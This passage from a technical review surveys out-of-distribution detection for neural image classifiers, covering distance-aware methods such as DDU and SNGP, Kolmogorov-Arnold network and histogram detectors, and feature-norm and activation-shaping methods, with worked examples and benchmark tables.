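| Softmax | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| DUQ | 93.7% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| DDU | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |

DUQ did worse than softmax on all three datasets, most clearly on CIFAR-100, where it failed to train at all on the hundred classes. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' comparison, DUQ was slightly ahead of softmax on house numbers, at 94.0% against 93.2%, so the ranking on that dataset depends on details of training. The results favour DDU's density estimate over a local output that the network learns during training.

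Mukhoti and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture of clear and ambiguous digits and tested them on Fashion-MNIST. With VGG-16 and LeNet, neither of which has residual connections, the feature densities of clothes and digits overlapped. A residual network with spectral normalisation separated them much better. They note that residual connections already make a network sensitive to its input, so these connections may account for part of DDU's performance.

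ImageNet-O is a collection of photographs chosen because ImageNet classifiers mistake them for known classes. Both methods scored far lower on it, though DDU's lead over softmax was larger. DDU's AUROC was 59.4% with a standard residual network and 63.2% with a wider one, while softmax's was about 50% with both. Even with spectral normalisation, the feature densities of these images overlapped heavily with those of familiar images.

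### Tests by other groups

DUQ, DUE and DDU share several developers at Oxford. Other groups have found the benefits of distance awareness to be less consistent.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether the scores also identify wrong predictions on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images. On CIFAR-10, the chance that a correct prediction got a more confident score than an incorrect one was 78.2% for softmax, 83.3% for SNGP, 77.3% for DUQ and 67.3% for DDU. They conclude that only SNGP consistently beats softmax, but on simulated driving scenes SNGP scored 85.3%, slightly below softmax's 85.4%. DDU scored 46.7% on those scenes, which is worse than guessing.

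These images still belong to the familiar classes, so a poor result doesn't show that a method fails to detect novel classes. Experiments that varied the strength of the constraint challenge distance awareness more directly. If these methods worked by preventing collapse, a stronger constraint should help, at least up to a point. On rotated digits, a stronger penalty in DUQ went with worse uncertainty estimates, with a correlation of −0.83 between penalty strength and uncertainty quality. For methods with a bi-Lipschitz constraint, Postels and colleagues found no strong link between the constraint's strength and novelty detection.

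They suspect that the distance measure is at fault. The bi-Lipschitz condition uses straight-line distance between pixel values, which reflects little of what an image shows. Sliding a fine checkerboard of black and white pixels in the MNIST format sideways by one pixel flips every pixel. The original and shifted images are then 28 apart, the greatest distance possible in that format, although they look the same. Changing a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8 at a much smaller distance. An extractor that preserved pixel distances would place the two checkerboards further apart than the two digits.

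Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) examined feature collapse directly on toy data in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*. Bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced collapse, mostly through the residual connections. Training the network to reconstruct its input, another proposed remedy, did not prevent it.

The constraints improved detection on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but brought no significant gain on CIFAR-100 or on images of tissue samples. They also made networks less accurate on familiar classes that looked different from the training images. For example, a classifier trained on grey digits misclassified more coloured ones if its extractor had to preserve colour, although a network that responds to colour can also flag those digits as unusual.

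A recent benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) also has mixed results. The table shows AUROC for near and far OOD images. Its ImageNet results don't include DUQ.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.2% | 91.2% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| DUQ | 85.7% | 90.2% | – | – |
| SNGP | 84.7% | 88.4% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
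| DDU | 89.9% | 93.5% | 68.1% | 79.8% |

DUQ and SNGP scored lower than the ordinary network throughout. DDU scored higher than it on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet DDU scored two points higher on far images and almost ten points lower on near ones. Collapse is most likely for near images because they share most of their visible properties with the familiar classes.

### Using an earlier layer

If an extractor discards information step by step, an earlier layer may still contain information that the last layer lacks. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) avoids retraining by using features from an intermediate layer of an already trained classifier. The method compresses these features and fits a Gaussian distribution to each class, as DDU does with features from the last layer.

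They choose the layer by measuring neural collapse, the tendency of all training examples of a class to converge on the same features late in training. They measure it as the share of the features' total variance that lies within classes. If two equally common classes are centred at −1 and 1 and each has a standard deviation of s, this share is s²/(s² + 1), which falls below their cutoff of 0.2 when s is below 0.5. Among the layers above the cutoff, they pick the one where assigning each image to the nearest class centre is most accurate.

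In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation delayed neural collapse until the final layer. Without it, collapse came earlier, but some layers before the collapse separated the classes about as well as the final layer did. An ordinary network can therefore contain features similar to those that spectral normalisation is meant to produce.

Jimenez and Katzfuss repeated Mukhoti and colleagues' test of distinguishing digits from clothes. For VGG-16, using an intermediate layer instead of the last one raised AUROC from 93% to 100%, even though the network has no residual connections. For a residual network, AUROC was 99% with the ordinary last layer, with spectral normalisation and with the intermediate layer, so the test was too easy to show a difference between the remedies.

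Neural collapse differs from feature collapse, as Jimenez and Katzfuss acknowledge. Their measure uses only familiar images, so it doesn't show where novel ones land. Tightly clustered classes can make novel inputs easier to spot, as in Liu and Qin's comparison of CIFAR-10 images and house numbers. The measure can help in choosing which layers to try, but only a test with novel images shows whether those layers work.

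### Do large pretrained extractors collapse less?

They plausibly should, because an extractor has to keep the information its training tasks require. If the example with x₁ and x₂ had a second task whose label depended on x₂, an extractor trained on both tasks would have to keep both numbers, and (1, 1000) would stand out. Training on many classes, or on telling each image apart from all others, should similarly preserve more properties than training on ten classes. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that training a network to tell each image apart from all others on very large datasets might also produce a well-organised feature space.

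The available evidence comes from detection scores. Charpentier and colleagues trained DUE on CIFAR-100 with different kinds of pretraining and averaged its detection results over five novel datasets. The average was 80.0% without pretraining, 72.4% after pretraining on only a tenth of CIFAR-100, 81.7% after pretraining on all of it and 90.2% after pretraining on ImageNet. A second, density-based method improved less with ImageNet pretraining, from 85.8% to 89.1%.

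Charpentier and colleagues didn't measure whether ImageNet pretraining reduced the number of novel images that landed among familiar features. Pretraining also raised DUE's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 72.4% to 82.4%, and a network that classifies familiar images more confidently is easier to use as a detector even if collapse is unchanged. Khanna and colleagues didn't measure collapse either, so their good results with CLIP and DINOv2 may not come from less collapse.

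Pretraining also changes what counts as novel. One of the five datasets, STL-10, consists of photographs from ImageNet, so the pretrained extractor had already learned to distinguish such images. A result on STL-10 shows that DUE can reject images outside CIFAR-100's classes, but it doesn't show that the extractor would separate images unlike anything in its pretraining data from familiar ones.

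## Spline networks that show which regions training has changed

In a network of local neurons, a weak response indicates that an input is novel. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, instead measure how much training has changed a network's response to the input. If training changes the response only near the training data, a novel input should get the same response as before training. They use Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which nearly meet this condition.

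### Curves made of bumps

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) passes the number on each connection through a learned curve, whereas an ordinary network multiplies it by a learned weight. The neurons in a KAN only add up the results. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed this design in *KAN* and named it after the theorem in which Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that functions of one variable and addition are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region.

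Each curve is a B-spline, a weighted sum of fixed bumps:

spline(x) = Σᵢ cᵢBᵢ(x)

Training adjusts the coefficients cᵢ. The designer divides a range of x, such as −1 to 1, into G intervals. The curve is usually built from G + 3 cubic bumps, each non-zero on at most four neighbouring intervals. The gradient of the loss with respect to cᵢ is proportional to Bᵢ(x), so a training example changes at most four coefficients per curve. If no training value falls under a bump, training does not update its coefficient. Canevaro and colleagues call this local neuroplasticity.

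The same property should help a network keep old knowledge while it learns a new task. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Rahman, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained KANs on five addition tasks in turn. The networks forgot almost nothing when the numbers were binary, but they clearly forgot earlier tasks when the numbers were decimal, though less so with a finer grid. KANs also forgot on image classification and language tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute forgetting to overlap between the values that different tasks send through the same curve. Such overlap would also weaken a novelty detector, because a novel image would look familiar if its values fell under bumps that training had already changed.

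### Comparing a trained network with its untrained copy

The detector works on the features of an already trained classifier. Canevaro and colleagues create a KAN with random coefficients, copy it, and train only one of the two on the features of the familiar images. For a new input, they compute the difference between the two networks at every curve:

Δ = |trained curve(x) − untrained curve(x)|

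The score is the median of these differences, and the detector flags the input if the score is below a threshold.

An example with one feature needs only one curve. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses triangular bumps centred at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8, each reaching zero at the neighbouring centres. Suppose every training value lies between 1 and 2 or between 6 and 7. Training can then change only the coefficients of the bumps at 1, 2, 6 and 7. Suppose it changes them by +0.8, +0.6, +0.5 and −0.5.

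| Input | Position | Actual difference | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | among the training data | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2.5 | just outside | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | between the two groups | 0 | 0 |
| 6.2 | among the training data | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 6.5 | among the training data | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20 | far outside | 0 | 0 |

The detector correctly flags the input at 4, which a check on the smallest and largest training values would accept. It is less reliable at 2.5, because the bump centred at 2 extends beyond the data. Narrower bumps would extend less far but could leave gaps between training values. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC, averaged over six novel datasets, was 87.2% with 5 intervals, 91.7% with 10 and 94.1% with 100, with no further gain at 200.

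The last column of the table follows a formula that Canevaro and colleagues give as another way of writing the difference:

Σᵢ |cᵢ(trained) − cᵢ(untrained)| Bᵢ(x)

This is only an upper bound. The actual difference is the absolute value of the summed changes, so changes of opposite sign can cancel, as they do at 6.5. Where the bound is zero, the difference is also zero, so untouched regions still score zero. However, a region with a zero score isn't necessarily untouched, because a familiar input can also score zero.

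Using the median reduces this problem, since the two networks' curves are unlikely to cross at the same input for most features. Canevaro and colleagues give a related reason for using it, which is that a coefficient may happen to start at the value that training would give it. On CIFAR-10, the median's AUROC was 94.1%, compared with 92.0% for the mean, 90.8% for the minimum and 55.0% for the maximum.

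If one of a hundred features takes an impossible value, the differences for that feature drop to zero, but the median barely moves, so the detector may miss the anomaly. This matters most when the detector works directly on measurements, because a feature extractor may spread one strange value over many features.

### Terms that act everywhere

The curves in most KANs have a second part, which is not local. Liu and colleagues found that training worked better with the full formula

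φ(x) = w_b · silu(x) + w_s · Σᵢ cᵢBᵢ(x)

where silu(x) = x / (1 + exp(−x)) is a smooth version of ReLU, and w_b and w_s are learned. Any training example can change w_b, which affects the curve at almost every x. A change in w_s rescales all the bumps at once, including those that no training value has touched.

In the spline layer of timekan, an open-source library, a grid with five intervals between −1 and 1 has cubic bumps that end at −2.2 and 2.2. Beyond these points only the SiLU term remains. *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) likewise notes that values can leave the grid between the layers of a convolutional KAN, which then works much like an ordinary network with SiLU activations. For large positive x, SiLU is almost equal to x, so a KAN's class scores can grow without limit far from the data, as a ReLU network's do.

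The SiLU term could also make the detector wrong. Suppose training raises w_b from 0.3 to 0.5. At x = 10, the bumps are all zero in both networks, but the curves differ by 2.0, more than at any point in the table above, so the detector would treat an input far outside the training range as very familiar. At x = −10, the difference is only 0.0001, because SiLU approaches zero on that side.

Canevaro and colleagues mention the extra SiLU term, but their formula for the curve leaves it out. Their argument holds if the detector compares only the spline parts and the scale w_s stays fixed. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), a theoretical study, states a similar restriction explicitly, limiting its results to networks without the SiLU term.

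Another way to handle values outside the grid is to move the grid during training so that it follows the values that reach each curve, as Liu and colleagues do. This would cause a problem for this detector, because refitting the coefficients to the new bumps can also change the curve where there is no data. Canevaro and colleagues instead rescale the features with a histogram so that the training values spread over the whole grid. If this rescaling clips values above the training maximum to the end of the grid, they become indistinguishable from the maximum. Canevaro and colleagues left the rescaling out of a test on medical records in which one measurement was up to 1,000 times too large.

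Their optimiser, AdamW, also changes coefficients that the training data doesn't affect, because it shrinks every coefficient slightly at each step. With their learning rate of 0.1 and a decay setting of 0.01, a common default, each step removes 0.1% of a coefficient. Over 50 steps, a coefficient of 0.1 that the data doesn't affect would shrink by about 0.005. This is small compared with the changes in the example, but a region without training data may not score exactly zero.

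### The L-shaped dataset

A bump is local in one feature only, so a single-layer KAN records which values each feature took but not which values occurred together.

Canevaro and colleagues show the consequence with training points that form an L. If the vertical arm covers x₁ from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 3, and the horizontal arm covers x₁ from 0 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 1, the point (2.5, 2.5) is far from both. But training has changed both curves at 2.5, because the horizontal arm contains points with x₁ = 2.5 and the vertical arm contains points with x₂ = 2.5. The detector therefore accepts the point, along with the rest of the 3 by 3 square.

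To fix this, they split the training data into clusters with k-means, train one network on each, and use the highest score. If each arm of the L is a cluster, neither network is trained on both coordinates of (2.5, 2.5), so one of the two differences is zero in each network. If the median of two numbers is the lower one, as in PyTorch, both networks score zero and the detector flags the point.

Each network still accepts a box, or several boxes if its training values have gaps, so clusters that run diagonally need further splitting. For points along the diagonal of a square, ten equal clusters would reduce the accepted area to a tenth of the square, though the data covers only a line.

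Canevaro and colleagues also tried adding features that combine the original ones. For the L, the sum x₁ + x₂ would be enough to flag (2.5, 2.5), where it equals 5, because it never exceeds 4 in the training data. They added 64 features from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, and this worked on the L. On the high-dimensional benchmarks, adding combined features gave a lower AUROC than clustering.

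A deeper KAN could learn combinations of features by itself, because the curves in its second layer receive sums over several features. But the trained and untrained networks would then send different values into those curves, so even a curve that training had not changed could give different outputs in the two networks. A difference in output would no longer show that training had changed that part of the curve.

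### How much depends on the clusters

On image features, the detector needs the clusters to work at all:

| Networks, one per cluster | AUROC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46.1% |
| 5 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 94.1% |
| 20 | 94.1% |
| 30 | 94.1% |

With one network, the result was no better than guessing and had a standard deviation of 16 points. A classifier's features tend to be high for some classes and low for others, so ten classes together cover most of each feature's range. A novel image that mixes features from several classes then has a familiar value for every feature.

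Ten clusters were enough for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Canevaro and colleagues used one cluster per class. The detector therefore relies on the extractor to group familiar images tightly, and any feature collapse in the extractor also affects the detector.

The choice of clustering algorithm made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, except that AUROC fell to 89.8% with DBSCAN. DBSCAN leaves some points without a cluster, and Canevaro and colleagues put these into a separate cluster. They attribute the drop to the wide region that this cluster can cover, which fits the explanation from the L. Taking the lowest score across the ten networks, instead of the highest, still gave 91.6%. This is less expected, because the lowest score should carry little information if, as they argue, only one network recognised each familiar image.

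Clusters also helped on a synthetic regression problem with no feature extractor. Inputs counted as novel if their target value was beyond a threshold, and the target depended on the input variables in combination. AUROC rose from 52.1% with one network to 69.4% with four. On two real datasets, of house prices and wine quality, one network reached about 71%, and adding more did not help.

The detector worked almost as well with far fewer training images. Its AUROC was 94.1% with the full CIFAR-10 training set, 93.9% with 1% of it, and 93.2% with 0.1%, or five images per class. The AUROC of a detector based on the distance to the nearest training examples fell from 92.2% to 88.9% with 1% of the data. Five values can change at most 20 of the 103 bumps in a curve with 100 intervals, so for so few images to suffice, the features of a cluster must either be concentrated in a small part of the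 range or match in enough places to affect the median.

The training task had little effect on how well the networks detected out-of-distribution inputs. When Canevaro and colleagues trained them to output a constant instead of classifying, AUROC rose by about 0.2 points on the image benchmarks and fell by about 3 on medical records. They explain that detection only requires training to change the coefficients that familiar inputs activate.

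### AdaptKAN's histograms

A histogram can register values without any training. Moody and Usevitch (2025), in *Automatic Grid Updates for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks using Layer Histograms*, first used histograms to decide when a KAN's grid should move. Their network, AdaptKAN, keeps one histogram for every input to every layer, with one bin per grid interval and two extra bins for values below and above the grid. After each batch of training data, it updates the counts:

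histogram ← (1 − α) × histogram + α × counts from the batch

AdaptKAN stretches the grid when too many values land in the extra bins and shrinks it when the bins at an edge are nearly empty. A single outlier adds α to its bin, and this amount decays by a factor of 1 − α with every batch. By default, AdaptKAN drops the bin once the amount falls to α(1 − α)ᵖ, where p is usually the number of batches in one pass through the data. An outlier that never returns therefore doesn't permanently extend the grid.

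The same histograms can serve as a novelty detector. Let Pⱼ(xⱼ) be the share of training values in the bin that contains feature j of the input. With N features, the score is

(1/N) Σⱼ log Pⱼ(xⱼ)

A low score means the input has many unusual values. Adding the logarithms treats the features as independent, and Moody and Usevitch acknowledge that the score captures only each feature's own distribution.

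Counts can nevertheless detect the novel point in the L-shaped example without clusters. If the L is divided into five unit squares with equally many points, and each feature has three bins, the first bin holds 60% of the values and the other two hold 20% each. Points at the corner of the L then score −0.51, points further along the arms score −1.06, and the novel point (2.5, 2.5) scores −1.61. A threshold between −1.06 and −1.61 separates the novel point from all the training data. This works because both of its values are rare.

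The method fails when a point combines common feature values in a new way. Suppose half the training points lie near (0.5, 0.5) and half near (2.5, 2.5). Each feature then has half its values in the first bin and half in the third. The point (0.5, 2.5) is far from both groups, but it gets the same score as they do, −0.69. Flagging it would require a record of combinations or a separate histogram for each group.

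Empty bins are also a problem because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Under the printed formula, one value in an empty bin gives the whole input the lowest possible score, so a usable version needs a small minimum in each bin. The sum is very sensitive to a single strange feature, while the median in Canevaro and colleagues' detector is barely affected by it.

Histograms need far less memory than the KAN detector. Moody and Usevitch estimate that the KAN detector's memory scales with features × clusters × grid intervals, and their histogram detector's with features × bins. This understates the difference, because each cluster's network also has a separate curve for every output. With 512 features, ten clusters, ten outputs and 100 intervals, the KAN detector stores about 5.1 million coefficients, while histograms with 200 bins store about 102,000 numbers.

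### Is it locality or bookkeeping?

Canevaro and colleagues argue that the splines themselves matter. When they replaced every curve with a histogram that recorded only whether a familiar value had fallen in each bin, AUROC on CIFAR-10 dropped from 94.1% to 85.3%. They attribute the drop to the lack of smoothing between neighbouring bins.

But yes/no bins also discard how often each value occurred, the information that solved the L. If the test kept the median, the score was also almost binary, because a median of zeros and ones is nearly always 0 or 1. Most images on the same side would then be tied.

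Moody and Usevitch's results suggest that the missing counts were important. They tested plain histograms of the classifier's individual features, without AdaptKAN, splines, clusters or a trained detector. The histograms reached 93.1% on CIFAR-10, within about a point of the KAN detector, and 80.5% on CIFAR-100, where the KAN detector reached 83.4%.

The constant-target experiment supports the same conclusion. The size of AdamW's steps depends little on the size of the gradient, so even a small prediction error can move a coefficient noticeably. Training then mainly marks which bumps the data has activated. Locality is still necessary, but histogram bins are also local, since each ignores values outside a short interval.

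The remaining gap could come from the splines' smoothness or from the clusters, which only the KAN detector had. A histogram with counts for each cluster, scored the same way as the KANs, would separate the two explanations. Neither group reports that comparison.

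## Ordinary networks whose activations shrink on unfamiliar inputs

A compact support neuron's formula makes its output zero outside its ball. Networks without local neurons can also respond weakly to unfamiliar inputs, either because their developers trained them to do so on examples of such inputs or as a side effect of ordinary training. Neither cause guarantees a weak response to every unfamiliar input. A trained response depends on how well the examples represent later inputs, and a side effect has to be measured on each network.

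### Predictions that drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a network's outputs often approach a fixed value as its inputs become more unusual. This value is usually close to the "optimal constant solution", the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input:

f* = the constant f that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

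Here L is the training loss and the yᵢ are the N training labels. For a softmax classifier, f* assigns each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, so the probabilities are equal if the classes are equally common. For regression with squared-error loss, f* is the average training label.

The experiments covered eight datasets, including photographs, skin lesions, faces and product reviews. The unusual inputs included noisy photographs, sketches and reviews by other customers. Kang and colleagues measured how unusual a test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. Their score was the average probability the classifier gave to the right answer, which is 0.5 if the two sets look alike and 1 if the classifier can always tell them apart. As this score rose, the predictions of both the convolutional networks and a text transformer moved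 closer to the constant.

Shrinking logits alone would push a classifier towards giving every class equal probability. But the same drift appeared in networks that predict a number and its variance, and their predicted variance grew on unusual inputs. The outputs were therefore moving towards the constant, not simply towards zero.

Most of the unusual inputs, such as sketches of dogs, still belonged to the training classes. The experiments therefore give less evidence about new classes, which most detectors have to catch. The results are also averages over whole datasets, but a detector has to separate individual inputs.

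Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to each layer's trained weight matrix, which responds strongly to only a few directions. Familiar features lie mostly along those directions. Novel features lie along them less, so the layer passes on a weaker signal from them. If each layer passed on 90% of a familiar signal and 30% of a novel one, 73% of the familiar signal would remain after three layers but only 2.7% of the novel one. The biases, which don't depend on the input, would then determine the output.

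Their measurements support each step. As they rotated digits or added noise to photographs, the weighted sums in the later layers shrank, and a smaller share of the features lay along the strongest directions. The output computed from the biases alone was close to the optimal constant. The pattern also appeared in an ImageNet classifier and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

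Some unfamiliar inputs increased activations instead. Digits altered to fool the classifier produced larger activations than the originals in every layer. A network that estimated age from faces behaved as expected on blurred photographs, but speckled noise increased its activations and made it predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

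The drift is useful only if the constant is a safe answer. In one test, a network could name one of ten classes or abstain, and it predicted the reward for each choice. Naming the right class earned 1, naming a wrong one earned −4, and abstaining earned 0. The average reward for naming a given class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that has drifted to the constant abstains. The network abstained more often as the images got noisier. An ordinary classifier cannot abstain, so it still names a class.

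### Unusual images and scaled images

Activations can shrink on unfamiliar inputs even though Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% along almost any ray, because the two results concern different changes to the input. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by t multiplies every logit by t. The size of the logits therefore depends on the length of the input and on how strongly the network responds to its direction. The theorem covers inputs whose length grows without limit in a fixed direction, while rotating a digit or blurring a face mainly changes the direction.

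Suppose a familiar image and a noisy one have the same norm, and the gap between the logits of two classes is 8 for the familiar image and 1 for the noisy one. The network's confidence is then 99.97% on the familiar image and 73% on the noisy one. Multiplying every pixel of the noisy image by 8 raises its gap to 8 and its confidence to 99.97%.

Kang and colleagues' theory assumes inputs of limited length, so it doesn't cover points far out along the ray. It applies to deep ReLU networks trained on two classes by an idealised form of gradient descent. In such a network, each layer has essentially one direction that matters, and the output is small if the features in any layer have little component along that direction. They hypothesise that novel inputs produce such features, and support this with measurements but don't prove it.

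### Feature length as a score

If novel inputs produce weaker features, the length of the feature vector, ‖f‖, can serve as a detection score. Ordinary training gives some reason to expect this. Without a bias, the logit of class k is ‖wₖ‖ ‖f‖ cos θₖ, where θₖ is the angle between the features and the class weights. Once an example points towards the right class, longer features raise its confidence and lower the loss. van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, derive a length that is enough for a confidence above 1 − ε with K classes:

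‖f‖ > [log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(K − 1)] / g

Here g is the gap between the two largest logits, divided by the feature length. With ten classes, ε = 0.01 and g = 0.5, a length of 13.6 is enough. Training rewards such lengths on familiar examples but neither rewards nor penalises them on novel inputs.

*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) applies the score to intermediate parts of the network, called blocks. It alters familiar images to stand in for novel ones, then picks the block where familiar images have the largest norm relative to the altered ones. The paper reports better detection than existing methods but notes that unseen images can activate a network's filters.

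To explain the shrinkage, Kang and colleagues measured the features after multiplication by the next layer's weights. The result can shrink even when the features keep their length. Suppose the next layer uses only the first of two features. A familiar input's features (9.5, 3.1) and a novel input's features (3, 9.5) both have a length of about 10, but the layer receives 9.5 from the familiar input and 3 from the novel one.

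*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) similarly splits features into directions that strongly affect the logits and directions that barely do. The length of the full feature vector combines both parts. Far OOD images were easier to detect from the directions that barely affect the logits than from the full features. For near OOD images, detectors that modify the activations worked better when restricted to the directions that strongly affect the logits.

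### Training for a small response

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, set out to increase the difference in feature length between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In their digit classifier, features had an average length of 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for unfamiliar images, but the two ranges overlapped. They added example unknowns, images from none of the familiar classes, to the training data and changed the loss in two steps.

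The Entropic Open-Set loss, J_E, keeps the usual −log p_c for a familiar example of class c. For an example unknown it is the average of −log pₖ over all C classes, which is smallest when every class has a probability of 1/C. The Objectosphere loss adds a penalty on feature length:

- for a familiar example, J_E + λ max(ξ − ‖f‖, 0)²
- for an example unknown, J_E + λ‖f‖²

The constant ξ is the minimum length for familiar features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With ξ = 50 and λ = 0.01, the penalty for features of length 30 is 4 for a familiar image and 9 for an example unknown. At length 60, it is 0 for the familiar image and 36 for the example unknown.

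If the last layer has no biases, a zero feature vector gives every class the same probability, which minimises J_E for an unknown example. Feature vectors perpendicular to all the class weights also minimise J_E, because they leave every logit at zero. Zöngür and colleagues point out another direction that also minimises J_E because it raises every logit equally. The length penalty makes the zero vector the only minimum.

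With J_E alone, the average activation lengths were 50.1 for digits and 1.5 for unfamiliar images. With the Objectosphere loss they were 76.8 and 2.2, so most of the relative shrinkage came from J_E, which trains the network to give all classes equal probability on unfamiliar images.

The table shows the share of familiar images that a network both accepted and classified correctly when the threshold let through 1% of novel images. The digit networks used handwritten letters as example unknowns, and the CIFAR-10 networks used half of the CIFAR-100 categories. The CIFAR-100 test images came from the other half. The last column uses softmax confidence multiplied by feature length.

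| Familiar and novel images | Plain softmax | Extra class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere | Objectosphere × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Devanagari characters | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% | – |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% | 43.3% |

The gains are large on digits and much smaller on photographs, and they depend on the choice of example unknowns. A digit classifier trained with CIFAR photographs as unknowns didn't learn to reject letters, but one trained with letters did learn to reject the photographs. Dhamija and colleagues conclude that good example unknowns should resemble the familiar classes.

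### Magnitude collapse

That advice can backfire when the example unknowns closely resemble a familiar class. Van den Bergh and colleagues found that losses that shrink the features of such unknowns also shrink those of the familiar class. They call this magnitude collapse. The familiar features move towards the origin, where the loss puts the unknowns, whereas in feature collapse novel inputs end up among familiar features.

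Researchers trained networks from scratch on small CIFAR tasks and on three ImageNet tasks in which the example unknowns were increasingly similar to the familiar classes. On CIFAR, every method that used example unknowns beat ordinary training, by up to 5.9 points on a measure that combines classification and rejection. On the hardest ImageNet task, the Objectosphere loss and outlier exposure, which is nearly the same as the Entropic Open-Set loss, mostly did worse than ordinary training. A network with an extra class for the same example unknowns didn't show this decline, so their similarity to the familiar classes can't be the only cause.

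The two shrinking losses can worsen results on familiar classes that resemble the example unknowns. In a handwriting test, the familiar classes were digits and the example unknowns were the letters a to m, which include i and l, similar to 1, and g, similar to 9. Networks trained with the shrinking losses accepted and correctly classified between 58.1% and 88.7% of the 1s, depending on the loss and the detection score. For the digits other than 1 and 9, the figure was always above 96.7%. With the other training methods, the figure for every digit was between 83.8% and 98%.

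The average feature length of a class explained up to 38% of the variation in how well the network recognised that class on the hardest ImageNet task, and mostly less than 10% on the easiest. On CIFAR it explained up to 80%, yet the shrinking losses improved results there, so a strong link to feature length isn't harmful in itself.

An extra class avoids the collapse because the network has to be confident in that class too. Long features help raise that confidence, by the inequality above, which counteracts the shrinking. The features of unknown images were still somewhat shorter than those of familiar ones, much as after ordinary training. Detection scores that use feature length worked well with this network, but they often worsened the results of networks trained with the losses that shrink features.

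### Unusually large activations

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, observed nearly the opposite of shrinking in a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, trained on ImageNet. The average activation was nearly the same for all features on familiar images, but on photographs of unfamiliar plants it varied widely between features, and a few features had very high values. These few can be enough to produce a large logit.

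ReAct limits each feature to a ceiling c before the last layer:

fᵢ ← min(fᵢ, c)

It then computes the energy score, log(exp z₁ + exp z₂ + …), from the resulting logits. Unlike softmax confidence, the energy score depends on the overall level of the logits. The boot's logits of −3, −5 and −6 from the opening example give an energy score of −2.8, while logits of 7, 5 and 4 give 7.2.

Setting the ceiling at the 90th percentile of familiar activations lowered average FPR@95 over four novel datasets from 58.4% to 31.4%. It also lowered accuracy on familiar images from 75.1% to 73.8%, though a system can avoid this loss by classifying accepted images with the original features. A ceiling at the 65th percentile raised FPR@95 to 74.6%, which is worse than with no ceiling. On CIFAR-10, ReAct helped much less, lowering FPR@95 from 35.6% to 32.9%.

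An unfamiliar image can activate a few features strongly and still produce a weaker response overall. Suppose a familiar image activates ten features at 1 each, and an unfamiliar one activates nine at 0.3 and the tenth at 3. The total activation is 10 for the familiar image and 5.7 for the unfamiliar one, but their feature vectors are almost equal in length, at 3.16 and 3.13, because squaring gives the large value more weight. Capping each activation at 1 reduces the unfamiliar image's length to 1.35 and its total to 3.7.

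*Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) uses both patterns. Each feature in these networks is the average of a small map of activations across the image. *Catalyst* takes the average, spread or maximum of each map, caps these values, adds them up and multiplies an existing detection score by the total. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, FPR@95 was 57.5% with the energy score, 30.8% with ReAct and 17.0% with ReAct and *Catalyst* combined. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and the similar images of CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar inputs, the gain over the best earlier methods was marginal.

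### When each pattern holds

ReAct is one of a family of activation-shaping methods, which modify the features before scoring. ASH removes the weaker activations and scales up the rest, while SCALE scales the activations without removing any. ASH therefore strengthens the large activations that ReAct reduces, yet both work well on some networks.

*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on ImageNet classifiers of different designs. The table shows FPR@95 averaged over five far OOD datasets.

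| Network | Softmax confidence | Energy | ReAct | ASH | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.5% | 59.1% | 34.6% | 25.9% | 24.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.1% | 50.3% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 49.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 67.1% | 80.5% | 59.1% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Swin-B | 61.3% | 78.5% | 59.4% | 99.5% | 97.6% |

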